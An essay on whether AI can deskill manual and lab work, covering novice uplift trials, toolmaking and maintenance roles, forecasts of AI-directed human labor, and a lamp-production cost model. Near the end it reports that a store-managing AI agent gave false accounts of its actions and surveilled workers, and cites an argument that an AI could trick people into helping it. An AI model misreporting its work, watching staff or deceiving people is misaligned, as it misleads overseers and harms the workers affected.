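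The main measure was whether people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The groups did not differ by a statistically significant amount on any single task either, although the AI group did better on four of the five. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped.

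So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial with these completion rates would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed.

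The result partly supports both accounts of deskilling. Most novices did not complete the whole sequence, even with equipment, supplies and a library of instructions. But more than half of the internet group succeeded at one task that experts had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor. The laboratory was also harder to use than a kit, whose materials are already chosen. Participants had to pick theirs from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

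Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. This fits the wartime trainers' view that just telling people how to do something is a poor way to teach it. Over the eight weeks, the people using AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### What the trials show about newer models

AI looks far more useful when the whole task takes place on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The study reports this as 4.16 times the accuracy, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. The gap between this result and the laboratory results might seem to measure the value of manual skill.

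*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the larger trial, suggests that this is only part of the explanation. The researchers examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong, so some people failed because of bad instruction, whatever their manual skill. The 2026 models they tested no longer made several of the important mistakes and coped better with badly worded questions. That makes a larger benefit plausible today, but they tested only the models' advice, not what novices could do with it.

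Other tests of recent models cover the judgment that the skeptics emphasize. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave models the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint was enough to show they had the relevant knowledge. The scoring may be a little harsh, because it treats the laboratory's actual decision as correct when another might also have worked. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a similar test, in which models interpret raw data in 100 routine tasks. It reports progress from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but also remaining weaknesses.

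Experienced scientists seem to find the same imbalance. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

Repeating the trial would be the most direct way to measure the effect of newer models. The original trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and four new leading models came out while it was running. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI, published a proposal to hold such trials about every six months. A METR researcher helped run the original trial.

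More trials of the same design would compare only two levels of instruction. To compare instruction with redesign, researchers could randomly assign novices to do a harmless procedure, such as DNA purification, with either a kit or separate reagents, and with or without AI. If AI helped the people with separate reagents do as well as those with a kit, it would have replaced the redesign. If it helped only those with a kit, its benefit would depend on the redesign.

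## Skilled workers that simplified production still needs

A factory usually has only one set of dies for a part, so somebody has to keep them working, whereas a biologist whose purification column fails can replace it with a new one.

### Who keeps a simple job simple

Suppose a shop uses the drill jig described at the start for several years, with novices at the drill press. The drills go blunt, the bushings wear until the holes drift, the press develops a fault, and the customer changes the position of a hole in the design. The novices only know how to load a plate and pull a lever, so other people have to handle these problems.

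| Role | Work outside the simplified job | If nobody does it | When the loss appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process engineer | Chooses the order of operations and decides which need a tool | Each step is easy, but the parts do not fit together | At the next new product |
| Tool and die maker | Makes tools, corrects them after tryout and restores worn ones | Every part has the tool's error | When a tool wears or the product changes |
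| Machine setter | Mounts the tool, sets stops and speeds, and checks the first part | The machine stands idle or repeats one mistake | At the next changeover |
| Maintenance worker | Traces faults and repairs machines | The machine stays down | At the next breakdown |
| Inspector | Measures parts and judges whether a tool is drifting | Bad parts reach customers | Often only when customers complain |
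| Line leader | Covers absences, moves people and calls for help | One stoppage spreads to the next station | Within minutes or hours |

In a small shop, one person may do several of these jobs. A factory can run for months without a toolmaker if its tools are sound and its product stays the same, but it may not run for a day without someone who can repair a machine. Mistakes in these roles also do more damage. A toolmaker who misplaces a bushing spoils every plate until an inspector notices, whereas a machinist who marks one hole wrongly spoils only one plate.

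Toolmaking takes the longest to learn of the manual roles. Many toolmakers serve apprenticeships of four or five years, and one American program requires 10,000 hours of work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Machinists and Tool and Die Makers*, trainees often begin as machine operators and gradually take on harder assignments, and some machinists become toolmakers.

### A small share of the workforce

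Ford's survey of its own factory, excerpted in New Learning Online's *Ford on his Car Factory*, covered 7,882 different jobs. The 1% that took longest to learn, which included toolmaking, would be about 79 jobs. The survey's 1% is a share of jobs, and the closest figures for shares of workers come from Ford's foundry, where 5% of workers were fully skilled, and Willow Run, where the roughly one thousand tool designers equaled 2.4% of the plant's later peak workforce.

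American manufacturing had 12.8 million workers in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). *Computer Numerically Controlled Tool Programmers*, a workxyz page that reproduces official data, gives the number of people who program computer-controlled machine tools.

| Occupation | Workers | Compared with all manufacturing workers |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and die makers | 55,200 | 0.4% |
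| Machinists | 299,500 | 2.3% |
| Machine-tool programmers | 28,230 | 0.2% |

The percentages are slightly too high because some of these people work outside manufacturing. But the percentages also leave out engineers, maintenance workers, inspectors and line leaders, so the full share of skilled support is larger. Setters are hard to count because workxyz's *Multiple Machine Tool Setters, Operators, and Tenders, Metal and Plastic* lists 129,850 people in a category that combines those who set up several kinds of machine with those who only tend them.

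There is about one toolmaker for every 230 manufacturing workers, so a few experts serve many others, and they are hard to do without. Suppose a factory has 100 machines, each run by one novice. Each machine breaks down after an average of 50 hours of running, and one technician takes two hours to repair it. Four technicians can keep up to 96 machines running. Three can complete only 1.5 repairs an hour, so the number of running machines settles at 75, with most of the others waiting for repair. Losing one technician from a workforce of 104 therefore reduces output by more than a fifth.

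The skilled share of workers also tends to rise as factories automate simple jobs. *Training Unskilled Employees* (1998) reports that unskilled manufacturing employment fell across 19 rich countries between 1970 and 1994, while skilled employment stayed roughly level. The University of Michigan's *2026 Auto Workforce Transition Report* (2026) finds that Michigan's car industry is shifting toward higher-skill occupations.

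### Machine tools that still needed machinists

Numerical control moves a machine tool according to coded instructions, which came on tape in the 1950s and 1960s. It let managers test how much of a machinist's skill they could remove. A programmer in an office planned the cuts, and in theory the operator only had to set up the machine, load the metal and take out the finished part.

In *Forces of Production*, the historian David Noble quotes many managers who expected this to work. Cincinnati Milling Machine, the largest American toolbuilder, said in a course that operators would need only simple set-up and loading skills. A manager at TRW in Cleveland said once the tape was in and the controls were locked, "all you need is a robot".

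On the shop floor, castings varied, cutters wore down and tapes contained mistakes. John Glavin, who ran a $300,000 boring mill at Westinghouse, described a tape with 80 positions that skipped one of them. Getting the office to correct it would have taken about two hours, so he put the missing step in himself. Another program moved the table while a two-inch drill was seven inches deep in the metal, and the machine threw the drill fifty feet. Glavin then made sure he could read the tapes, although officially he did not have to.

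General Electric's plant at Lynn, Massachusetts, paid operators of tape-controlled lathes two grades less than operators of ordinary lathes, though they often did the same work. The union replied that the new machines needed at least as much skill, because operators had to check dimensions, allow for tool wear and stop the machine when something went wrong. A new program for a new part was more than 90% likely to contain an error. Newcomers transferred to better-paid work as soon as they could, so few learned to run the lathes well, and the plant had long stoppages and a lot of scrap.

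Some managers quietly paid individual operators a higher rate for more output. In October 1964 the other operators discovered that two men were getting it and walked out. The strike lasted a week and spread to about 600 people. General Electric later tried giving operators more responsibility. The company also moved machinists into programming after finding that its programmers knew too little about cutting metal.

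The machines were so expensive that it made little sense to save money on operators. Glavin's $300,000 mill, run 2,000 hours a year for ten years, cost $15 an hour before interest or repairs. If a cheaper operator saved 50 cents an hour, two extra minutes of stoppage per hour would cancel the saving.

Noble's account relies heavily on operators and union officials, who had a reason to stress how hard the work was. TRW, Boeing and other firms eventually raised the pay or grade of these jobs, which is better evidence that the work was hard because it cost them money. The trouble at Lynn is harder to interpret because low pay drove some workers away and angered the rest. Turnover and conflict, rather than the skill the work required, may explain some of the scrap.

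Some of Noble's own examples suggest that simplified production can manage with fewer skilled workers. At a small shop in Nebraska, a man with an intellectual disability ran a machining center, and the manager praised how carefully he loaded the parts and watched each step. Hamilton Standard, an aircraft supplier in Connecticut, halved its direct shop-floor workforce between 1969 and 1979 while output rose every year. Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022) write in *Automation After the Assembly Line* that computerized machine tools have been replacing semi-skilled workers since the 1970s. Today's machines are also far more reliable than Glavin's. However, machines that displace many operators can still depend on the skill of those who remain.

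Noble's most disputed claim is that the Air Force and company managers favored numerical control partly because it took planning away from the shop floor. With the alternative, record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while a tape recorded the movements, which the machine then repeated. A specialist in the field objected, in a letter to The New York Review of Books, that Noble's explanation does not work for the machine tool industry. The dispute does not affect the evidence about what operators had to do. Both methods needed an expert to produce the tape, though record-playback would have required more machinists and fewer programmers.

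Böhle and Milkau, in *Computerised Manufacturing and Empirical Knowledge*, report that manual experience and a feeling for machines and materials remained important in German machine building after computers took over the controls. They conclude that organizing production around skilled workers had many advantages over dividing the work as Taylor recommended.

### Skill inside jobs called unskilled

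Even people at the simplest machines learn things that no job description lists. Kusterer (1978), in *Know-how on the job*, called this "working knowledge". His main cases were bank tellers and the operators of machines that made paper cones. He distinguished the basic routine, which a newcomer could learn quickly, from the further knowledge that workers used when something, such as a bad batch of paper, interrupted it.

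Chow's *A factory worker's take on AI* describes similar knowledge in Hong Kong textile factories that owners called automated. A worker known as Auntie Yee spent more than 30 years minding a machine that drew fibers through rollers. The fibers often broke, and she had only a moment to rejoin them. She adjusted her movements to the machine's pace, the strength of the fiber and the temperature of the room. Fibers also jammed the machine. The factory supplied no tool for clearing them, so she made a hooked knife from a sharpened blade and scrap plastic. Another Hong Kong worker, Master Yuen, cast new needles for foreign-made knitting machines every six months, at a time when there was no maintenance service.

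These factories still needed toolmaking and repair, and had left some of both to workers on the shop floor. A firm that counts only its official toolmakers and mechanics can therefore underestimate how much skill it relies on, and may discover this when it replaces long-serving operators with temporary staff.

These accounts do not show that the jobs took decades to learn. Auntie Yee may have learned to keep the machine running in a few weeks, then spent the next 30 years getting better at it. Ford's workers also kept improving after they counted as proficient.

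Short trials are likely to miss this kind of skill. If something unusual happens with one part in 200, a trial of 50 parts has a 78% chance of including no unusual event. A novice and a veteran could then look equally good. A fairer comparison would include worn tools and poor material.

### People behind robots

Robots that seem to work alone can depend on even more hidden labor. *Behind the Curtain*, a 2026 Just Tech essay based on a year of research in a robotics laboratory, describes a humanoid robot that hugged a speaker at a conference while a person out of sight directed its every movement with a headset and remote control. At a robot race, four engineers worked around one machine, two steering it and two holding a frame in case it fell.

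Repairs in the laboratory often took between several days and two weeks. One engineer estimated that a repair took ten hours of continuous work, and even experienced people made mistakes and had to take everything apart again. When a four-legged robot lost contact with its control system, the author asked what was wrong, and two engineers laughed and said there were "thirty possibilities".

Prototypes fail much more often than commercial machines, so the essay is poor evidence of how many people a mature robot needs. But it also mentions a commercial service, Waymo, whose safety chief told the US Senate in 2026 that remote staff in the Philippines help its driverless cars in situations the cars cannot handle. How much labor this involves depends on how many cars one person can support. If each car needed its own remote worker, Waymo would only have moved the driver elsewhere, whereas one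 worker per hundred cars would mean it had eliminated most of the driving work.

### Is there a shortage of toolmakers?

The US toolmaking workforce has halved in about 25 years, according to *Investing in Tooling Innovation Is Key to Reshoring Success*, which attributes the decline to cheaper Asian competitors. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the workforce to shrink by another 11% between 2024 and 2034, to 49,300, because computer-controlled machines and other automation will reduce demand for some of toolmakers' tasks. It expects the number of machine-tool programmers to grow by 12.8%, or roughly 3,600 people, over the same period, so some of the skilled work is moving from toolmaking to programming.

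A shrinking trade can still need many recruits. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* projects 4,700 openings for toolmakers each year, which over a decade equals 85% of the present workforce. Filling every opening with someone who had served a four-year apprenticeship would require almost 19,000 apprentices in training at any time, though experienced machinists could fill some of the posts sooner.

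The workers leaving the trade are often old. More than three-quarters of tool and die workers were 45 or older in a study that WCMU (2017) reported, so any of them still in the trade in 2026 are at least in their mid-fifties. IndustryWeek's *Tool and Dying* gave a similar figure and added that only 2% were under 35. A press needs a die before it can make a fender. Kristin Dziczek of the Center for Automotive Research, a Michigan research organization, was making this point when she told WCMU that "you don't have machines that make fenders".

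By October 2026, American companies could not launch or redesign vehicles "at scale" without Chinese tooling, according to a Center for Automotive Research paper described in *US Automotive Tooling 'No Longer Competitive,' Says New Study* (Putre, 2026). China supplied 43.1% of the industrial molds the United States imported in 2025. The paper is preliminary and based on about a month of interviews with people in the industry, some of whom would benefit from the government help it recommends.

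Earlier warnings are a reason for caution. In 2013 the consulting firm Harbour Results said that the North American car industry would need $15.2 billion of tooling a year but had the capacity to make only $9.3 billion. Cargo Business News' *Toolmaker shortage could stall in U.S. auto manufacturing* (2013) reported the firm's prediction of a 40% shortfall in the industry's ability to build vehicles within five years. Car production did not fall by nearly that much. Later, in Gardner Business Media's *North American Tooling Industry Faces Sharp Decline*, the firm's chief executive warned of the opposite problem, a 50% drop in orders for new vehicle programs. Brodine (2020), in *North American Automotive Tooling Spend Declines 31%*, reported a large fall in tooling spending during the pandemic.

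Such swings help to explain why shops train few people, since an employer who takes on an apprentice for four years cannot know whether there will be enough work at the end. The median toolmaker earned $63,180 in 2024, 35% more than the median metal or plastic machine worker. That is a modest reward for several extra years of training, so pay does not suggest a desperate national shortage either, though a single year's figures cannot show whether the gap is growing.

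A country can also import tools, so a shortage of toolmakers is less immediate than a shortage of mechanics. A die can come from China, but someone near the press has to set it up, correct it and repair it. IndustryWeek mentions a Chinese die maker that sent dies to American shops for finishing.

Employers disagree about how serious the wider skills problem is. *CAR Research Shows Automotive Employers Anticipate Near-Term Skills Gaps*, from the Center for Automotive Research, reports that 29% of employers in Michigan's automotive supply chain expected significant or extensive skills gaps within one to three years. Even one supplier's gap can hold up its customers.

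### How much of the skilled work AI could do

Toolmakers read drawings, calculate dimensions and design tools on a computer. They also file, grind and polish until the parts fit. AI can help most with the drawings, calculations and design, and a toolmaker who spends less time at a screen can finish more tools. Filing, grinding and polishing depend on tacit knowledge, such as how a surface should feel when it is time to stop grinding.

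Repair also combines reasoning with handwork. Suppose that each two-hour repair in the factory with 100 machines takes an hour to find the fault and an hour to fix it. If AI halved the diagnosis time, three technicians could keep up to 97 machines running instead of 75, which would more than make up for the missing fourth technician. If technicians spent nearly all of the two hours dismantling the machine, AI diagnosis would hardly help.

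The robotics laboratory had both problems. If thirty faults are equally likely and each test takes ten minutes, checking them one at a time takes about two and a half hours on average. Tests that each rule out half of the remaining faults would find the cause in at most five steps, or 50 minutes. An AI that knew the machine well might choose such tests, where they exist. But if the repair took ten hours, the total time for diagnosis and repair would fall by only about 13%.

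Choosing the next test may be difficult for AI. In the laboratory biology benchmark described earlier, models interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Machines may be easier to diagnose, because engineers designed them and can supply drawings and fault records. A useful trial would give technicians machines with faults known only to the researchers, randomly assign half of the technicians an AI assistant, and time diagnosis and handwork separately. Including novices would show whether AI lets novices replace technicians or only helps technicians work faster.

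AI could also make experts scarcer in the long run. Tsipursky (2026), in *Do Not Let AI Erase CNC Apprenticeships*, urges machine shops to keep beginners' jobs when they automate beginners' tasks. The article is an opinion piece without measurements, but the risk is plausible because many toolmakers start by operating a machine and move on to setting it up. If redesign leaves operators with nothing to learn, and AI takes over the simpler programming, shops will have to create dedicated training posts and pay people while they learn.

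## Whether an AI directing human workers would need redesigned work

An AI that helps a technician find faults sooner could keep more of one factory's machines running. Some researchers think AI could go much further, directing most of the people who do physical work and multiplying a whole economy's output. How quickly it could do so depends partly on whether those people would first need new tools and simpler products.

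### A forecast of tenfold output

The most detailed forecast of this kind is Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. Forethought is a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. Davidson and Hadshar expect physical production to grow in three stages once AI can do people's thinking for them: AI first directs human workers, then robots replace the workers, and eventually microscopic machines do the building.

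In the first stage, workers would wear phones or other sensors so that an AI could watch them and give each one specific advice. The AI would also coordinate people on large projects and use the recordings to improve the processes of whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that all this could raise physical output about tenfold, though they call their work a rough research note.

| Factor | Multiplier | Basis |
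|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average, and US laborers earn between $13 and $26 an hour |
| Better-run organizations | about 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm |
| More manual workers | about 2 | A guess at how many office workers would switch to manual work |

The factors multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10.

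For the first factor, they cite a study of mostly manual jobs in which one standard deviation of performance was about 20% of the average. A worker three standard deviations above the average would produce 1.6 times as much as the average worker. In a similar study, the figure was 1.9. If performance follows a normal distribution, only about one worker in 740 is that good, so the AI would have to raise ordinary workers to a level very few reach. Some of the gap may come from strength or stamina, which advice cannot supply. Taylor himself reported that only about one man in eight in the pig-iron gang could keep up the pace he set.

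The gap between workers' output also depends on how complex the job is. *AI's most important number has never been measured* cites 1990 figures from Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, in which the standard deviation of output is 19% of the average in simple jobs, 32% in moderately complex ones and 48% in complex ones. A worker three standard deviations above the average would then produce 1.6, 2.0 or 2.4 times the average output, respectively. Because workers differ less in simple jobs, coaching has less to add once redesign has made a job simple.

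The second factor comes from studies in which firms two standard deviations above the average were 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. Davidson and Hadshar chose two standard deviations instead of three because AI without advanced robots would be slower to improve a firm's physical equipment. The factor includes better processes as well as better planning, so it already contains some redesign. Leaving out the whole factor reduces the total from 12 to 4. The second factor may also overlap with the first, since some firms are productive because they employ better workers.

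Davidson and Hadshar say that this stage "only requires advances in cognitive capabilities", and that it could in principle happen quite quickly, depending on regulation and how well people adapt. That describes live advice and better scheduling reasonably well, but it is less accurate for a process improvement that needs new dies, or for millions of former office workers who need somewhere to work. Suppose a 1% rise in labor raises output by 0.6% when machines and buildings stay the same. Doubling both the number of workers and the productivity of each would then raise output 2.3-fold instead of fourfold, and the total would be about 7 instead of 12. Plants that run only one shift could do better by adding a second, since the new workers could use the same machines at night.

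### Objections and later forecasts

The researcher David Manheim objected that the estimate for individual workers assumes productivity is normally distributed. If a few workers are many times better than average, AI that brought everyone up to their level would achieve far more. Manheim argued that counting the dishes a cook prepares, for example, misses differences in consistency, quality and the ability to scale up. Benjamin Todd, who has written about differences in productivity, replied that most studies find roughly normal distributions, with clear exceptions only in elite knowledge work. Manheim conceded that he had no evidence of extreme differences among manual workers, but doubted that the usual data would reveal them.

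One study that Davidson and Hadshar cite elsewhere in their note fits Manheim's view. It measures performance in dollars and finds that people one, two and three standard deviations above average are 2, 7 and 25 times as productive as the median. But an AI may not be able to copy what makes someone exceptional. A participant in the discussion doubted that even ideal coaching would lift unproductive people into the top 0.1%, but thought the gains could be much bigger if AI redesigned factories from scratch.

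Other readers questioned the third factor. Manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so there may not be enough people to double the manual workforce. Some office workers might also prefer to live on benefits.

Forethought had not changed the outline by January 2026. In its *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill discuss the same sequence, beginning with AI-directed labor. A reader commented that tooling and supply chains, rather than design, have always been the bottleneck in manufacturing.

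In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, reaches a slower timetable for the early years. Using official tables of what 402 American industries buy from each other, he calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. But if AI able to do all human cognitive work arrived today, he expects that overall production would take several years to double, because suitable robots and the machine tools for making more of them are scarce. In the meantime, idle factories would restart and more people might move into factory work.

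Binder's model keeps production methods as they were in 2017, so it leaves out the gains from coaching and better management that make up most of the Forethought estimate. Both forecasts can therefore be right about what they cover. But a shortage of machine tools would slow AI-directed workers as well as robots.

### The case for live instruction alone

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the consequences of advanced AI, gave an early version of this argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. He said that even in an advanced factory, workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to do. If moving their hands is only about a tenth of the work, an AI that did the rest could make the same workers much more productive. Billions of people already have smartphones, and in his scenario an untrained person would wear one on a headset while the AI guided and coached them better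 than any human could.

Shulman compared average world income, on the order of $10,000 a year, with the more than $100,000 that some skilled workers earn in rich countries. He suggested that AI coaching could raise productivity five- or tenfold.

Another advantage of live instruction over ordinary training is that the AI would keep what it had learned when a worker quit. A firm that loses a trained worker has to train a replacement. If one novice spoiled a part in a new way, the AI could warn thousands of others the same day. A firm could also change its product without scrapping any tools.

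However, Shulman said that the five- or tenfold gain applies "if you ignore the delay of capital adjustment of building new tools". In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024), he said that doubling a country's labor force can double its output once capital has adjusted. He therefore supports AI-directed labor, but not the claim that instruction can do everything. Income differences between countries are also a poor measure of what coaching could achieve, because workers in rich countries have better machines, roads and power supplies.

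In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR asks whether a thousand unskilled people with cameras and earpieces could keep a population of AIs running if robots did most of the physical work. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks AI could run a society through people equipped this way a decade or more before robots could replace them. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because someone would have to be at each mine, telephone pole and crawl space to do the small part of the job that a machine cannot.

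Lee also imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much depends on unwritten details such as the right settings for one machine. They would have the expensive equipment but lack the knowledge needed to give instructions. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then, because automating the work is profitable, or that a very capable AI could recover it by experimenting. Experimenting costs much more on a chip production line than at a drill press.

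Knowing what to do would also not give a novice a steady hand. Wartime welders usually had more than 100 hours of instruction and practice before they began production work. The large laboratory trial of 2025 found no significant benefit from AI for novices. The models have improved since, but nobody has shown that live guidance can replace practice.

### The case that physical changes set the pace

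On this view, workers would need redesigned tasks and tools because advice cannot replace a tool that holds a drill in position. AI would shorten only part of the wait for these changes. If every firm wanted new tooling at once, toolmakers' backlogs would grow even if AI finished all the designs in a day. Shulman himself notes that American industry took several years to convert to military production in the Second World War.

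The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to this position, although they write about the spread of AI in general, not about novices and jigs. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their joint work, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". A summary with the same title gives their main analogy. Electric motors existed in the 1880s, but the gains in factory productivity did not come until the 1920s, because firms had to redesign their factories around the new source of power.

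In *On the Dynamo and Email*, Newport draws on the economist Paul David to describe how owners redesigned factories for electric power. A central steam engine had turned overhead shafts, which drove closely packed machines through belts. Owners at first fitted electric motors into this arrangement, often by replacing only the steam engine. They took decades to give each machine its own small motor.

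Electrification took forty years, much longer than the physical work required. Willow Run went from groundbreaking to full production in less than three years, with tens of thousands of new tools. Much of the delay must have had other causes, such as working out a better layout or waiting for old equipment to wear out. AI might shorten the search for a layout considerably, but owners would still hesitate to scrap machines that worked. Binder argues that such delays would postpone rapid growth by a few years at most, because AI workers would fit into firms more like newly arrived skilled workers than like a new kind of machine.

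The analogy is therefore good evidence that the benefits of new technology arrive late when the work around it stays the same, but weak evidence that the next redesign would take decades.

### The case that AI would redesign the work or buy it

An AI capable enough to direct a novice could probably also identify which step the novice kept getting wrong and change it. Some changes need almost no manufacturing, like Shingo's dish with two springs. For others, the AI could design a printed jig, and research systems already generate simple fixtures automatically. It could also avoid the slowest steps by designing the product around off-the-shelf parts.

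Davidson and Hadshar partly hold this view, since they count process improvements among the gains from AI. Shulman does too, since he imagines AI managers converting the car industry to make robots, with workers following their directions at each step. Similarly, Lee says that if robots had poor hands, people might have to redesign machines "to have bigger knobs", but the robots could then do most tasks. The same redesign would also help clumsy human novices.

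The AI could also skip the redesign by paying a factory that had already done it. GM and Ventec reached production in four weeks because suppliers already had most of the equipment. A customer of such a factory does not need to find novices or know how to make a die.

The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely mostly on this option. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, they argue that an AI could pay, trick or ask people to help it. They add that a superintelligent one might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. They do not say that the assistants would be untrained, and the laboratory would already have equipment and supplies. Their argument therefore depends on access to existing skills and facilities, not on AI being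 able to deskill manual work.

Buying works best for one customer at a time, because a factory with idle machines can take an order this week but can't serve every buyer in the economy at once. Binder expects investors to bid up the price of machinery and construction labor. An AI could probably buy 10,000 lamps, but a tenfold rise in the output of everything would require far more factories than exist.

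### AI agents that hired people in 2026

The first real cases look more like hiring skilled people than coaching novices. Around 1 April 2026, the startup Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an AI agent named Luna. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. AI Directory's *Andon Labs opens San Francisco store managed by AI agent Luna* says Luna also had a credit card, phone, email, internet access and security cameras. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and found contractors online.

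Blooloop's *Andon Market* reports that the AI agent Luna could not physically work in the shop, so it advertised for staff and interviewed people by phone. It hired two full-time workers to run the shop. They are legally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). At a café the company also set up, the lead agent handled the listings, résumés, interviews and offers itself before hiring a barista. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs says these businesses have no human "decision-makers".

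The workers did ordinary retail and café work, which firms had simplified long before, and the contractors brought their own skills. Luna managed them and made mistakes. KTVU mentions problems with staff schedules and large, unnecessary orders. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an OECD entry in an incident database, says that Luna gave false accounts of what it had done, watched employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

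Andon Labs also remained more involved than the phrase "no human decision-makers" suggests. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* describes how the company asked Luna to review the case of a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna first suggested a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after further guidance. The café seems to have lost money, since Andon Labs titled its own report "Why Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview Lost Money Running Andon Café", as listed in Gwern's *‘tech economics’ directory*.

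On the website RentAHuman, AI agents hire people for single errands. *Rentahuman.ai is a stunt, but the architecture is real*, a blog post by the software vendor Seampoint, criticizes the site for not checking workers' credentials or assessing whether a task is safe. That may be tolerable for taking a photograph, but an agent that needed a sound weld would have no way to tell whether the person it hired could weld.

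An AI can therefore already recruit people and give them jobs they know how to do. None of these cases tests whether it could talk an untrained person through skilled manual work.

### Ten thousand lamps, made three ways

An example can show what such a test would need to measure. Suppose a company wants 10,000 adjustable reading lamps and can hire only novices. It buys the electrical parts ready-made. Ten of the remaining operations, such as drilling the arm and bending the tube, can ruin a lamp if done badly, and the rest are easy. The company could use live AI instruction with ordinary tools, order conventional steel tooling, or print jigs and use live guidance for whatever the jigs don't control.

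| Assumption | Instruction only | Conventional tooling | Printed jigs with live guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before production starts | 1 week | 12 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Tooling, including replacements | None | $150,000 | $15,000 |
| Labor per attempt | 2 hours | 1 hour | 1.25 hours |
| Chance of ruining the lamp at each of the ten operations | 3% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

In all three cases, 40 novices work 40 hours a week for $20 an hour, about the middle of Davidson and Hadshar's range for laborers. Materials cost $20 per attempt. A ruined lamp wastes all its labor and materials, errors are independent, and nobody improves with practice. The AI, its cameras, ordinary machines, inspection and overheads cost nothing extra, and the design never changes. These figures are illustrative.

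With a 3% risk of spoiling a lamp at each of ten operations, about 74% of the lamps would be good, so the novices would have to start about 13,560 to finish 10,000 good ones. That would take 18 weeks and cost $814,000. Conventional tooling would take just over 18 weeks, including 12 of waiting, but would cost $558,000. Printed jigs would take about 11 weeks and cost $488,000.

The next table changes one assumption at a time:

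| Change | Instruction only | Conventional tooling | Printed jigs with live guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $814,000 | $558,000 | $488,000 |
| Wage of $13 | $624,000 | $487,000 | $396,000 |
| Wage of $26 | $976,000 | $619,000 | $567,000 |
| Tooling costs twice as much | $814,000 | $708,000 | $503,000 |
| Instructed novices have a 0.5% risk per operation | $631,000 | $558,000 | $488,000 |
| Instructed novices have a 10% risk per operation | $1,721,000 | $558,000 | $488,000 |

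When workers have only instructions, the cost depends far more on their error rate than on wages or tool prices. At an error rate of 10% per operation, only about 35% of the lamps would be good, and the order would take 37 weeks. If novices using printed jigs ruined a lamp at 3% of the critical operations instead of 0.5%, the total cost would rise to $625,000, and steel tooling would be cheaper.

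Even flawless instruction would cost $600,000, because each lamp would still take twice as long as with steel tooling. But instruction would be the cheapest option for a small order. Under the original assumptions, printed jigs become cheaper than instruction at about 440 lamps.

The number of workers matters most for speed. According to the time formula for break-even volume, a short wait before production matters more with a larger workforce, because the order takes less time to complete. With more than about 175 novices, instruction alone would be faster than printed jigs. With 400, the order would take under three weeks with instruction alone, almost four with printed jigs and nearly 13 with conventional tooling. This is the situation Shulman imagines, with a vast supply of workers directed by an AI. It would also require 400 workstations, which is the capital he warned about.

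A fairly small trial could narrow down the most important number, the risk of error in each critical operation. If novices under live guidance worked through 50 lamps, carrying on even after a mistake, they would perform 500 critical operations. They would make about 50 errors if the risk was 10%, 15 if it was 3%, and two or three if it was 0.5%.
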